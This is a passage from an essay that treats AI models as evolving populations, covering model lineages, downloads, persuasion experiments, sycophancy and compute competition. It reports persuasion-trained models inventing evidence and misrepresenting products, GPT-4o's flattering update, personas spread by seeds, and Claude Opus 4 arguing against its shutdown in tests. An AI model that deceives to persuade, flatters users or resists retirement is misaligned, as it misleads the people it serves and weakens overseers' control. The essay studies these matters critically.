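| Merging | A combination of several models' weights | Sexual reproduction | Averaging blends the parents' values |
| Distillation | Behaviour, learned from another model's output | Learning by imitation | One model can teach any number of unrelated ones |

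Fine-tuning is also Lamarckian, since what a model learns in training passes to the models that people derive from it. A method that takes less compute leaves the parent's weights unchanged and adds a small trained component, called an adapter, much as a bacterium can acquire a small extra ring of DNA. Wei and colleagues counted 243,502 fine-tuned models and 270,177 adapters, but only 14,455 merges.

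Merging models by averaging their weights loses variation that sexual reproduction, to which Laufer and colleagues compare it, preserves. In sexual species, a child receives whole genes from each parent, so a rare variant can survive intact for many generations. When models are averaged, a weight that is 0.2 in one parent and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4 in the child. If every model were the average of two random parents, the variance would halve each generation, and only about 3% would remain after five generations, leaving selection almost no variation to act on. Merging doesn't have this effect on Hugging Face because it is rare and fine-tuning keeps adding new variants.

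Eagle2.5-8B joins an image model to a language model, which do different jobs. Wei and colleagues classify it as a merge, but it is more like the union of microbes that produced the complex cell, except that both parent models can still reproduce separately.

A distilled model need not share any weights with its teacher. Hintze's taught model started from random weights and recovered only about a third of its parent's ability, but developers can also use distillation to add to the abilities of an already capable model. They may not need the consent of the teacher's owner. A November report on Chinese AI by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee cites federal investigations, which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of leading American models and replicate their capabilities. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution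 of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) counts distillation as a form of reproduction. By that definition, the American models have descendants in China that a family tree based on weights would not show.

Some abilities stay almost entirely within the lineages that already have them. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used Laufer and colleagues' data to study models that handle both images and text. Of the 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text-only models, 50 (0.2%) could handle both, compared with 66% of the fine-tunes of models that already could. This is strong heredity, even if the labels are imperfect. The ability spread through a few founders with many offspring, and the three most prolific accounted for almost half of the links between image-and-text parents and image-and-text offspring.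 But about 60% of image-and-text models had no recorded parent, and some of these probably contain an existing language model that their developers didn't list.

### Downloads, offspring and use

To say that one model is fitter than another, researchers need a measure of reproductive success. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) compares three measures for about 1,500 leading open-weight language models: downloads, derived models, and the amount of text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many different models. Chinese models were ahead of American ones on all three by early 2026, but the rankings of individual families differ. Alibaba's Qwen leads in downloads and derived models, while DeepSeek, also Chinese, leads on OpenRouter. Meta's Llama had 476 million downloads by March 2026, second to Qwen's 942 million, and accounted for 11% of new derived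 models in February, but its recorded share of OpenRouter use had fallen from 37% to zero within a year.

Downloads are the easiest measure to count, but perhaps also the easiest to misread. Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. An automated test that fetches a small model every hour adds 720 downloads in a 30-day month, while a company that copies a model to its own servers once and runs it for a year adds one. Repeated requests like these inflate the counts of small models most. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records, which remove duplicates, because the public counts are less precise. Extreme values don't always distort a study's results, though.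 *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined what popular models have in common, and its main findings were largely unchanged when the most-downloaded 1% were removed.

Offspring look closer to biological fitness, but most of them are dead ends. In Wei and colleagues' network, only about 5% of derived models had recorded offspring of their own. Wei and colleagues also compare each of these models with its parent. For the 90 days after a model's release, they calculate

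index = (*X* − *Z*) ÷ (*X* + *Y* + *Z*),

where *X* is the number of new models that build on it but not on its parent, *Z* is the number that build on the parent but not on it, and *Y* is the number that build on both. The average was −0.53, so developers mostly kept building on the parent. A low score doesn't mean that a model is bad. A fine-tune with five offspring scores −0.90 if its parent gains another hundred in the same period, however good the fine-tune is.

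Counts of a model's descendants also depend on developers disclosing which model they built on. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the parent model. Spam can inflate the counts, and Lambert and Brand attribute most of a June 2024 spike in derived models to it.

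Usage is the best guide to which models win compute, but much of it can't be observed. OpenRouter records only the requests that pass through it, and its figures cover just the ten most-used open models each month. Llama's zero therefore means no Llama model was among those ten. A family with many models, like Qwen, can look less popular than it is. A wordy model would also seem more successful than a concise one that did the same work.

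### Why companies adopt Chinese models

The House committees' report helps explain why people choose one model over another, which none of these counts can show. The committees write that American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive with leading American systems". In an earlier letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee quoted the company's chief executive, Brian Chesky, as saying that Airbnb preferred Qwen to American alternatives because Qwen was "fast and cheap". An analyst interviewed by Fortune (2026) gave similar reasons.

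In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a million tokens of output cost $50 with Anthropic's Fable model, more than fifty times the price of about $0.87 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The committees argue that Chinese developers can charge so little partly because state investors support them through heavy losses. Later versions of a model do not inherit a subsidy, just as they do not inherit a one-off price cut. But the subsidy matters less to companies that run the models themselves. IANS reports that Airbnb and DoorDash have paid nothing to any Chinese developer. They save money because the weights are free and the models are good enough, and a fine-tuned descendant can inherit both advantages.

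Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used, as the same companies show. Airbnb's customised Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that, according to the committees, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the past year, but their use in the American economy is hard to track.

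Hendrycks expected selection to favour systems that companies cannot easily replace. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families on a significant scale and thinks that replacing one model that is built into a larger system could take six months. It could switch away from most of the others almost immediately, so it keeps most of them for other reasons.

The committees examined only three companies in detail, and they wanted to persuade Congress to act against Chinese models. They had little incentive to call these models cheap and capable, so those reasons for using them are probably accurate, but they don't show how much each one mattered. Safety was not one of the reasons. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery, who expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front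 end cost". If he is right, a hidden flaw would not slow the spread of a cheap model.

### Whether this is natural selection

In a post on the forum LessWrong, bturtel describes natural selection as a force already shaping AI, regardless of what people intend. Open-weight models vary, they resemble their relatives, and some leave vastly more descendants than others. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection also require these differences in reproduction to depend on inherited traits, and a family tree alone can't show that they do.

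Equally good models can have very unequal success. Suppose that two such models have one offspring each, and that every new developer builds on one of the two at random, with a probability proportional to the number of offspring it already has. In the long run, there is an even chance that one of them will have more than three quarters of all the offspring, and early luck decides which one. Developers on Hugging Face plausibly behave a little like this, since a popular model has more tutorials, more compatible software and a more familiar name.

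Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested whether the popular models are the best. They report that about 30 out of two million models, or 0.0015%, receive 95% of all downloads. They evaluated more than 2,000 models from four family trees, comparing relatives of the same size, which take the same compute to run. In every tree, some rarely downloaded fine-tunes beat the most popular models. Among the descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, the best one answered 96.0% of a set of mathematics questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for the popular version. Over 90% of these overlooked models had no documentation of what they were good at, so users could not easily find them. Some of the gap may come from fine-tunes being trained on questions similar to those in the test, but selection for quality within a family still seems weak.

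Selection looks stronger between families than within them. According to Lambert and Brand, the best Chinese open-weight models overtook the best American ones in people's blind comparisons of answers in December 2024, and Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads about seven months later. The share of new derived models based on Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Better performance probably contributed, but Alibaba also released far more models than most of its competitors, in many sizes, with 66 models in the Qwen3 series alone. A family can therefore grow because its developer keeps releasing new models for others to build on, even if no single model has more descendants than its rivals.

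This evidence, together with the reasons that companies give, makes it likely that some selection for cheap, capable and adaptable models is under way. Whether to call that selection natural depends partly on whether millions of users count as breeders, as discussed earlier. None of these studies measured whether deceptive or manipulative models leave more descendants, so they neither support nor refute Hendrycks's prediction.

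Laufer and colleagues have published their data, so a first test of selection would be fairly easy. Researchers could compare fine-tunes of the same parent from the same month and check whether those with permissive licences later have more offspring. Even if they do, the reason might be that experienced developers prefer such licences and also make better models. Hugging Face could rule out this kind of explanation for at least one trait by showing a random half of its visitors each model's score on a standard test, then checking whether they built on high scorers more often than the other visitors did.

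## Competition for human attention

A family tree of models can show that one model has more descendants than another, but not whether it gained them by misleading people. Researchers have come closer to answering that with experiments in which they reward models for winning over an audience and count how often the models make things up.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social-media posts. The models worked from real descriptions of electronics on Amazon, biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

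For each item, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read both, wrote their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the readers' thoughts. Both methods resemble a short period of selective breeding, with the audience choosing which versions the model is trained to produce.

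El and Zou used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to check the pitches for misrepresentation. They also used it to check the speeches and posts for figures that were not in the source, which they count as disinformation. The table gives the results for text feedback, using 1,024 new items per task.

| Task | Model | Comparisons won against the untrained version | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
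|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign speeches | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign speeches | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social-media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social-media posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing in Pakistan reported 80 deaths, but the article's figure was at least 78. Populist language in the speeches also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

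The paper's abstract gives these changes as relative increases, which makes them look larger. Its 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is an increase from about 17 to 49 flagged posts out of 1,024 for Qwen. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The version of Llama with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation.

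Deception can't explain most of the gains either. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of their comparisons, 5.9 percentage points above even, while the share containing misrepresentation rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, nearly all of the gain would have come from something else, such as a livelier style. Misrepresentation seems to have increased alongside whatever the audience liked, much as accuracy fell in Pilgrim and colleagues' market when agents paid for every word.

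Simulated audiences have limits. GPT-4o-mini may prefer text that resembles its own, and real customers can check a claim or return a product. The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated people. The main experiment used short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou instead used profiles listing age, sex, education, income and type of home area, misrepresentation and populism still rose. On average, however, disinformation in the speeches did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

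El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on 38 people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks. The participants also could not check whether a pitch was true. If people start sending AI assistants to shop for them, though, language models will be the actual audience for sales pitches.

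A model's provider can refuse to let others train it for such purposes. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### When persuasion is the only reward

A later experiment put much stronger pressure on models to persuade (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*). It used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and a larger one played a juror. Over three rounds, the prosecutor argued from a fixed list of evidence, and the juror stated how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much that probability changed.

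With jurors who began at 10%, training raised the average change from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller of two prosecutor models and from 37 to 86 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for.

Harris had shown that selection favours deception if deception adds to fitness, but had given no evidence that it does. In these trials, deception probably did add to fitness. After allowing for differences between cases and prompts, Wei, Desai and colleagues found that misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror to change its belief were among the tactics most closely associated with success. Logical argument was also associated with success, but the reward did not depend on whether the persuasion was honest.

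The prosecutors may not have known that they were inventing evidence. As training went on, they became worse at recognising the same false claims when asked directly. Further training made them almost perfect at recognising such claims, but they used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Deception grew without any need for a plan to deceive, as in the killdeer.

Penalizing the models for each forbidden tactic did help. It cut use of those tactics by more than half, and the models still became about 26% or 27% more persuasive, a much smaller gain than without the penalty. But the penalty relied on a judge that read every argument and had the complete list of evidence, and few customers or voters are in that position.

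### User ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

Users helped select for flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version praised people too readily, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that month, OpenAI said it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. In the training stage it describes, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

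A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is

(1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval,

where *w* is the weight on approval. If *w* is 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.76 to 0.58. If *w* is 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.68. The preference switches at 0.5, even though neither answer has changed and nobody has decided to reward flattery. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

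OpenAI also used users' reactions to decide whether to release the update. It gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. The users seemed to like the new one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery at that stage and released the update because of the favourable results. A thumbs-up records only that a user liked an answer at the time, and the user may not discover until much later that a flattering answer was bad advice.

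OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. This supports Boudry's observation that companies hurry to fix models that behave badly. It also supports Drexler's worry that selection will make AI good at pleasing people in harmful ways, because the flattering version had beaten the older one in the comparison that decided its release. OpenAI caught this extreme case within days, but a model only slightly more flattering than the older one might have passed the same comparison without causing enough trouble for anyone to withdraw it.

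OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery before release, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let behaviour problems block a release even when users' ratings are good. Under these changes, users' reactions remain part of the selection, but the developer has more reason to overrule them.

### How GPT-4o came back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user whom GPT-4o had helped through anxiety and depression praised its "warmth and understanding". *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that OpenAI reversed its decision for paying customers within days. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025), the chief executive, Sam Altman,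 announced the model's return on 12 August, along with a higher usage limit for GPT-5's reasoning version.

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after restoring it, because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. If that percentage refers to all users, it understates demand, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. Some of them protested again. Fortune (2026) reports that thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived while Altman was a guest on a live podcast, where he said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept".

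This time OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but the model remained available to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

In breeding, a trait helps a model persist by affecting the people who decide what to run, just as a friendly temperament helps a dog by affecting its owner. Attachment therefore works as a survival trait when a company listens to customers who are attached to a model. The episode doesn't establish how much of the effect came from attachment, however. OpenAI says that users also wanted more time to move their creative work to another model. Many were annoyed about losing a choice without warning, and they might have objected to the removal of a colder model too.

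The warm tone that people liked in GPT-4o has also outlasted the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a friendly style and controls for warmth. This is heredity only in a loose sense, because OpenAI's designers reproduced the trait on purpose and did not need to copy any weights. It also made GPT-4o easier to retire, because users who mainly wanted a warm tone could get it from the newer models. OpenAI then removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o. Selection, if it acted here, favoured a conversational style more than any particular model.

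In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) writes that GPT-4o inspired the campaign for its own return and doubts that this success was luck. Lopez offers no evidence that the model organised the campaign, and the protesters' own reasons are enough to explain it. A future model could still be harder to retire because it has learned from accounts of this episode that such campaigns work.

### Personas that users copy

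Lopez mainly studied personas, which are smaller units than models. While reading hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts, Lopez noticed users who believed they had awakened a conscious being in ChatGPT. These personas had similar themes, especially spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Users posted long manifestos on the personas' behalf and often adopted a joint name for themselves and the persona. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase in early April.

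Two kinds of text helped the personas spread. Seeds are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Spores are files that describe one persona so that a user can restore it in a new conversation or move it to another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds with GPT-5, and about half produced the expected kind of persona. Some users also published manifestos, hoping developers would include them in the training data of later models.

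Seeds could evolve. People and chatbots rewrite them, a copied seed may produce a persona like the original, and some versions may lead more users to pass them on. But Lopez gathered the cases by hand and did not count how often people copied each seed, so the essay can't show that one version spread more than another because of what it contained. The cases also come from what people chose to post, so users who tried a seed and lost interest would mostly be missing.

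The resemblance between personas is weak evidence of copying. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. One of Lopez's reasons is that users were upset to find what they took for their own insights in other people's posts. If GPT-4o tended to produce the same kind of persona in many conversations, the personas would look related even if no one had shared a seed, just as people who drink from the same contaminated well can all fall ill without infecting one another.

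Both can happen together. Suppose that GPT-4o produces 1,000 new personas a month without any seed, and that each persona leads, through copying, to an average of 0.8 others. The total number of personas that eventually result from each month's 1,000 is

1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5,000.

Because the reproduction number is below one, the copies would die out once the model stopped producing new personas spontaneously, even though four fifths of all personas would be copies and the spread would look like a successful epidemic. Lopez saw activity fall noticeably in August 2025 and attributes this to the removal of GPT-4o. The fall is consistent with heavy dependence on one model, though GPT-4o soon returned for paying users and Lopez was still finding new cases.

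Lopez calls a persona parasitic if the relationship harms the user, and judges that most are, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs. In Tierra, by contrast, Ray could see which programs lived off others. A commenter on Lopez's essay objected that the users may think they are helping conscious beings in trouble. On this view, the users are misguided altruists, and calling them hosts is like describing Christianity as a text that infects people without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a parasite is still a parasite even if its host feels happy and wants to share the feeling.

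The commenter made a stronger point about prediction. Seeds spread because people decide to post them, so predicting which seeds will do well requires knowing why people post them. A believer might share a text that claims to be conscious and ignore an equally well-written one that doesn't. *Persona Parasitology* (2026) takes up the same challenge but starts with the theory of parasites, asking what it would predict about personas.

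Spread is easier to measure among AI agents than among people, because software can record every message. Pilgrim and colleagues knew which prompts were copied in their simulated market. In the OpenAI evaluation that Brennan and colleagues describe, the agents improvised a message board that let text spread widely among them. To detect selection, investigators would also need to know which messages other agents reused, and whether rewording a message changed how often it was reused.

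Researchers could run a similar test with people by publishing several harmless prompts that differ slightly in wording, each with its own invisible tag, and counting how many conversations began with each. If the same wording started the most conversations in several separate groups of users, its content would be the likely reason.

### Half the uploads, few of the listeners

In music, the number of copies can be a poor measure of attention. Deezer, a French streaming service, uses software to detect tracks made entirely by AI. The Next Web (2026) reports that these made up roughly 10% of daily uploads in January 2025, 34% that November and 44% in April 2026. StereoNET reports that by June they made up more than half on peak days, or almost 90,000 tracks a day.

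AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer classed up to 85% of those streams as fraudulent in 2025. If the share were 2% and 85% of those streams were fraudulent, people listening to AI music would account for 0.3% of all streams.

AI tracks do not seem to have displaced human uploads either. Between January 2025 and April 2026, AI uploads rose from 10,000 a day (10% of the total) to 75,000 (44%), while other uploads rose from about 90,000 a day to about 95,000. Listeners ignored most of the added AI tracks.

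The gap also arises partly because uploads are all new, while streams include decades of familiar songs, which puts new tracks by humans at a disadvantage too. Deezer also makes AI music harder to discover. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), written for the company, reports that by October 2026 Deezer had kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations and planned a switch that would let users exclude them from searches as well. The 1% to 3% therefore reflects Deezer's choices as well as its customers' taste.

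Listeners may not be deliberately avoiding AI music. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users believe they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's own data show that 57% of people have some. A single track would be enough to count, so AI music could still make up a tiny share of listening.

An experiment with computer games also suggests that people don't reject AI work because of its origin. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people designed simple games with the help of an AI coding agent, and a language model designed others with no human guidance. Other participants tried a game and said how much they would pay to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version it was based on. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for games that AI designed alone and 37 cents for those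 that people designed. Games by professionals in creative industries also fetched less than the AI's. Telling buyers who had designed a game made no detectable difference.

Conlon and Schwardmann chose which games each buyer tried, so their experiment removes the hardest part of competing for attention, which is reaching people in the first place. A product good enough to hold people's attention may never reach them. On Deezer, for example, a new track arrives on the same day as well over 100,000 others.

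The fraud also shows that a model can gain compute without attracting a human audience. In the scheme that The Next Web describes, someone generates thousands of songs, uploads them in bulk and pays for bots to play them. If the royalties exceed the costs, the uploader has a reason to generate more. The music generator then gets more use because it is fast and cheap, and how the songs sound hardly matters because its customer is the uploader rather than the listener. Deezer's detection software discourages this by lowering the return on each track, like the penalty in the experiment with the trials.

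### Consumers and mates

Tyler Cowen, who had asked Hendrycks for a formal model in 2023, returned to the subject in March 2026. His Marginal Revolution post *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* compares a customer choosing an AI model with an animal or person choosing a mate.

Cowen considers selection on AI models relatively benign because he sees nothing in it comparable to women's preference for "cads", men who sleep around. A woman who chooses such a man may end up worse off, but their sons may sleep around too and give her many grandchildren. Her genes can then spread, including any that incline women towards such men. A customer has no such stake in a model's descendants. If a model pleases its users, its developer earns money and makes more like it, and if it doesn't, they can refuse to buy the next one. Cowen expects this to favour both usefulness and sycophancy.

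The contrast holds for inheritance, because a customer's tastes do not pass into the model with the purchase, but the two can still become linked through which users stay and rate the model's answers. A chatbot that flatters people will tend to keep the users who enjoy flattery and lose the others, who then no longer rate its answers. Suppose that half of its users enjoy flattery and 95% of them stay each month, compared with 85% of the rest. After a year with no new users, 79% of the remaining users would be people who enjoy flattery. A developer who trained the next version on their ratings would make it more flattering, which would drive away more of the others. Flattery could spread in this way even if each user's choice were bad for that user in the long run.

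Cowen makes an exception for armed forces, which may buy models for their ability to kill. He expects armed forces to value obedience extremely highly, so he thinks the danger would come from evil or badly mistaken people rather than from the models' own tendencies. Boudry had already made much the same point about killer robots. Cowen suggests it might be good for the consumer market to grow as a counterweight.

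That suggestion assumes that the people who choose a model also bear the consequences of its answers. Someone who asks ChatGPT for advice does, but when a company buys a model to write sales pitches, its customers read the pitches and are harmed by any false claim. Cowen leaves open whether AI in finance will evolve more like consumer models or military ones, and the answer may differ within the industry. Savers can stop using a model whose bad advice loses them money, whereas a model that sells them investments has to satisfy the firm that earns the commission.

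## Competition for compute

A model needs chips to serve its customers, so models can compete for hardware much as animals compete for food. Since the 1920s, ecologists have had equations that predict when competitors can share a resource and when one will drive out the other.

### Competitive exclusion

In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgii Gause grew two single-celled species, *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum*, in the same tubes and fed them bacteria. Either could live there alone, but together *P. aurelia* multiplied and *P. caudatum* died out. Gause also paired *P. caudatum* with *P. bursaria*, which fed mostly at the bottom of the tube, and both survived. When one competitor eliminates another, ecologists call it competitive exclusion. They expect it when two populations depend on the same limited resource in nearly the same way and conditions stay constant.

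Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out the standard equations. For two populations, 1 and 2,

growth of population 1 = r₁ × N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂ × N₂) ÷ K₁

growth of population 2 = r₂ × N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁ × N₁) ÷ K₂.

| Symbol | Meaning in ecology | Meaning for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| N | Size of the population | Compute running the model |
| K | Carrying capacity, the size the population reaches alone | Compute the model would have with no competitor |
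| r | Growth rate when there is plenty of room | How quickly new users adopt the model |
| α₁₂ | Effect of one member of population 2 on population 1, compared with one of population 1's own members | Use that model 1 loses for each unit of model 2's use |

The coefficient α measures how much two niches overlap. For a model, a niche is a set of tasks, prices, speeds and customers. If half the people using model 2 would otherwise have used model 1, and each person needs about the same amount of compute, α₁₂ is roughly 0.5.

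Suppose model 1 has a capacity of 100 units of compute and model 2 a capacity of 80. If both coefficients are 0.5, the models settle at 80 and 40. Neither can then grow further, because 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 100 for model 1 and 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 80 for model 2.

With both coefficients at 0.9, model 1 excludes model 2. At its full 100 units, model 1 takes up 0.9 × 100 = 90 units of model 2's room, which is more than the 80 units model 2 has. Model 2 can't exclude model 1, because at its full 80 units it takes up only 0.9 × 80 = 72 of model 1's 100 units.

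| Both coefficients | Use of model 1 | Use of model 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 86 | 20 | 106 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Model 2 survives only if the coefficients are below 80 ÷ 100, or 0.8. Its developer could save it by making it less like model 1, or by cutting its price enough to raise its capacity. At a capacity of 92, for instance, model 2 would keep about 11 units even with coefficients of 0.9. Growth rates affect only how long the models take to reach these outcomes.

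If both coefficients are above 1.25, whichever model is established first keeps the other out, even if the first is the worse model. A coefficient above 1 means that a competitor's use harms a model more than the same amount of the model's own use. That could happen if companies built so much software around one model that newcomers found it hard to adopt anything else.

### Models in different sizes

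AI companies sell models for different niches. Anthropic's Haiku models are small and cheap, Sonnet models are larger, and Opus models are larger still. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists each withdrawn model's retirement date and recommended replacement. The recommended replacement for a recent model is nearly always in the same size class. For example, Sonnet 5.5 replaces Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 5.5 replaces Opus 4.5. A model's closest competitor therefore seems to be its successor, as the equations would predict if overlap is greatest within a size class.

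| Model | Date in the model's name | Retired | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | February 2024 | July 2025 | 17 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |

The smallest of the three Claude 3 models lasted longest, possibly because a very cheap model loses few customers to larger new models. But these dates reflect Anthropic's decisions, not how much people used each model. Anthropic promises roughly a year of service from release for its newest models, so a lifespan of twelve or thirteen months may reflect little more than company policy.

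Data on actual use after a release are much scarcer. The declines of Llama on OpenRouter and of GPT-4o in ChatGPT both look like competitive exclusion. But OpenAI had also made a newer model the default in ChatGPT, so GPT-4o's decline partly reflects that decision.

A company with complete records could estimate the overlap directly. If use of a new model levels off at 100 units and use of the older one settles 60 units lower, the coefficient is 0.6, provided nothing else changed. In a growing market, new customers would make the older model's loss look smaller, so the company would underestimate the overlap unless it released the new model in some regions before others and compared the regions.

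### Why companies retire models

AI companies withdraw models all at once, whereas a losing population under the Lotka–Volterra equations shrinks gradually and can survive at any size in its own niche. For example, Anthropic told developers on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, after which every request to the model will fail.

Anthropic says it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. A provider has to load each model's weights into the memory of many chips and keep spare chips ready for sudden demand, even if few people use the model.

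Suppose that a model needs 50 chips on standby and one more for every 1,000 users. With 500,000 users it occupies 550 chips, or 1.1 per thousand users. With 5,000 users it occupies 55 chips, or 11 per thousand, which is ten times as many chips per user. Similarly, animals that hunt or defend themselves in groups do worse when they become rare, which ecologists call the Allee effect. The basic equations of population growth leave this effect out, and in them a population grows fastest per individual when it is small.

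Retirement is also reversible. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes to make old models available again one day. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available, in part, it says, because many users and researchers found it particularly compelling.

Another of Anthropic's stated reasons for preserving weights is the danger that models will misbehave when they face shutdown, which bears on Hendrycks's argument about systems that beg not to be switched off. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, and misbehaved when the test left it no acceptable way to object. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and, in the case of Opus 3, tried to act on the preferences the model had expressed.

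A model's objections can therefore affect what happens to it. The promise to preserve weights gives no advantage to models that object more, because it covers every public model. Continued service for Opus 3 was selective, but it is a single case in which the model's popularity and its stated preferences both favored keeping it in service.

### Research, training and serving customers

Developers need compute to test ideas and train new models as well as to serve customers, so customer demand determines only part of how they use their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that companies report how they divide their compute, as one of three measures of how fast AI is advancing. Most outside estimates are less detailed. The research group Epoch AI estimates the compute of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic,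 Meta and SpaceXAI, but its figures for each company combine research, training and serving users.

The economics of research suggest why success with customers may not bring a model a larger share of its developer's chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

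Labour here includes work by AI systems. Doubling compute while labour stays the same raises the pace of progress by 37%, and doubling both doubles the pace. If AI doubles the amount of research labour, each additional research chip becomes 46% more productive, so the company has a reason to buy more of them. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli calculates that the figure is below half after allowing for the extra compute Anthropic would have added in response.

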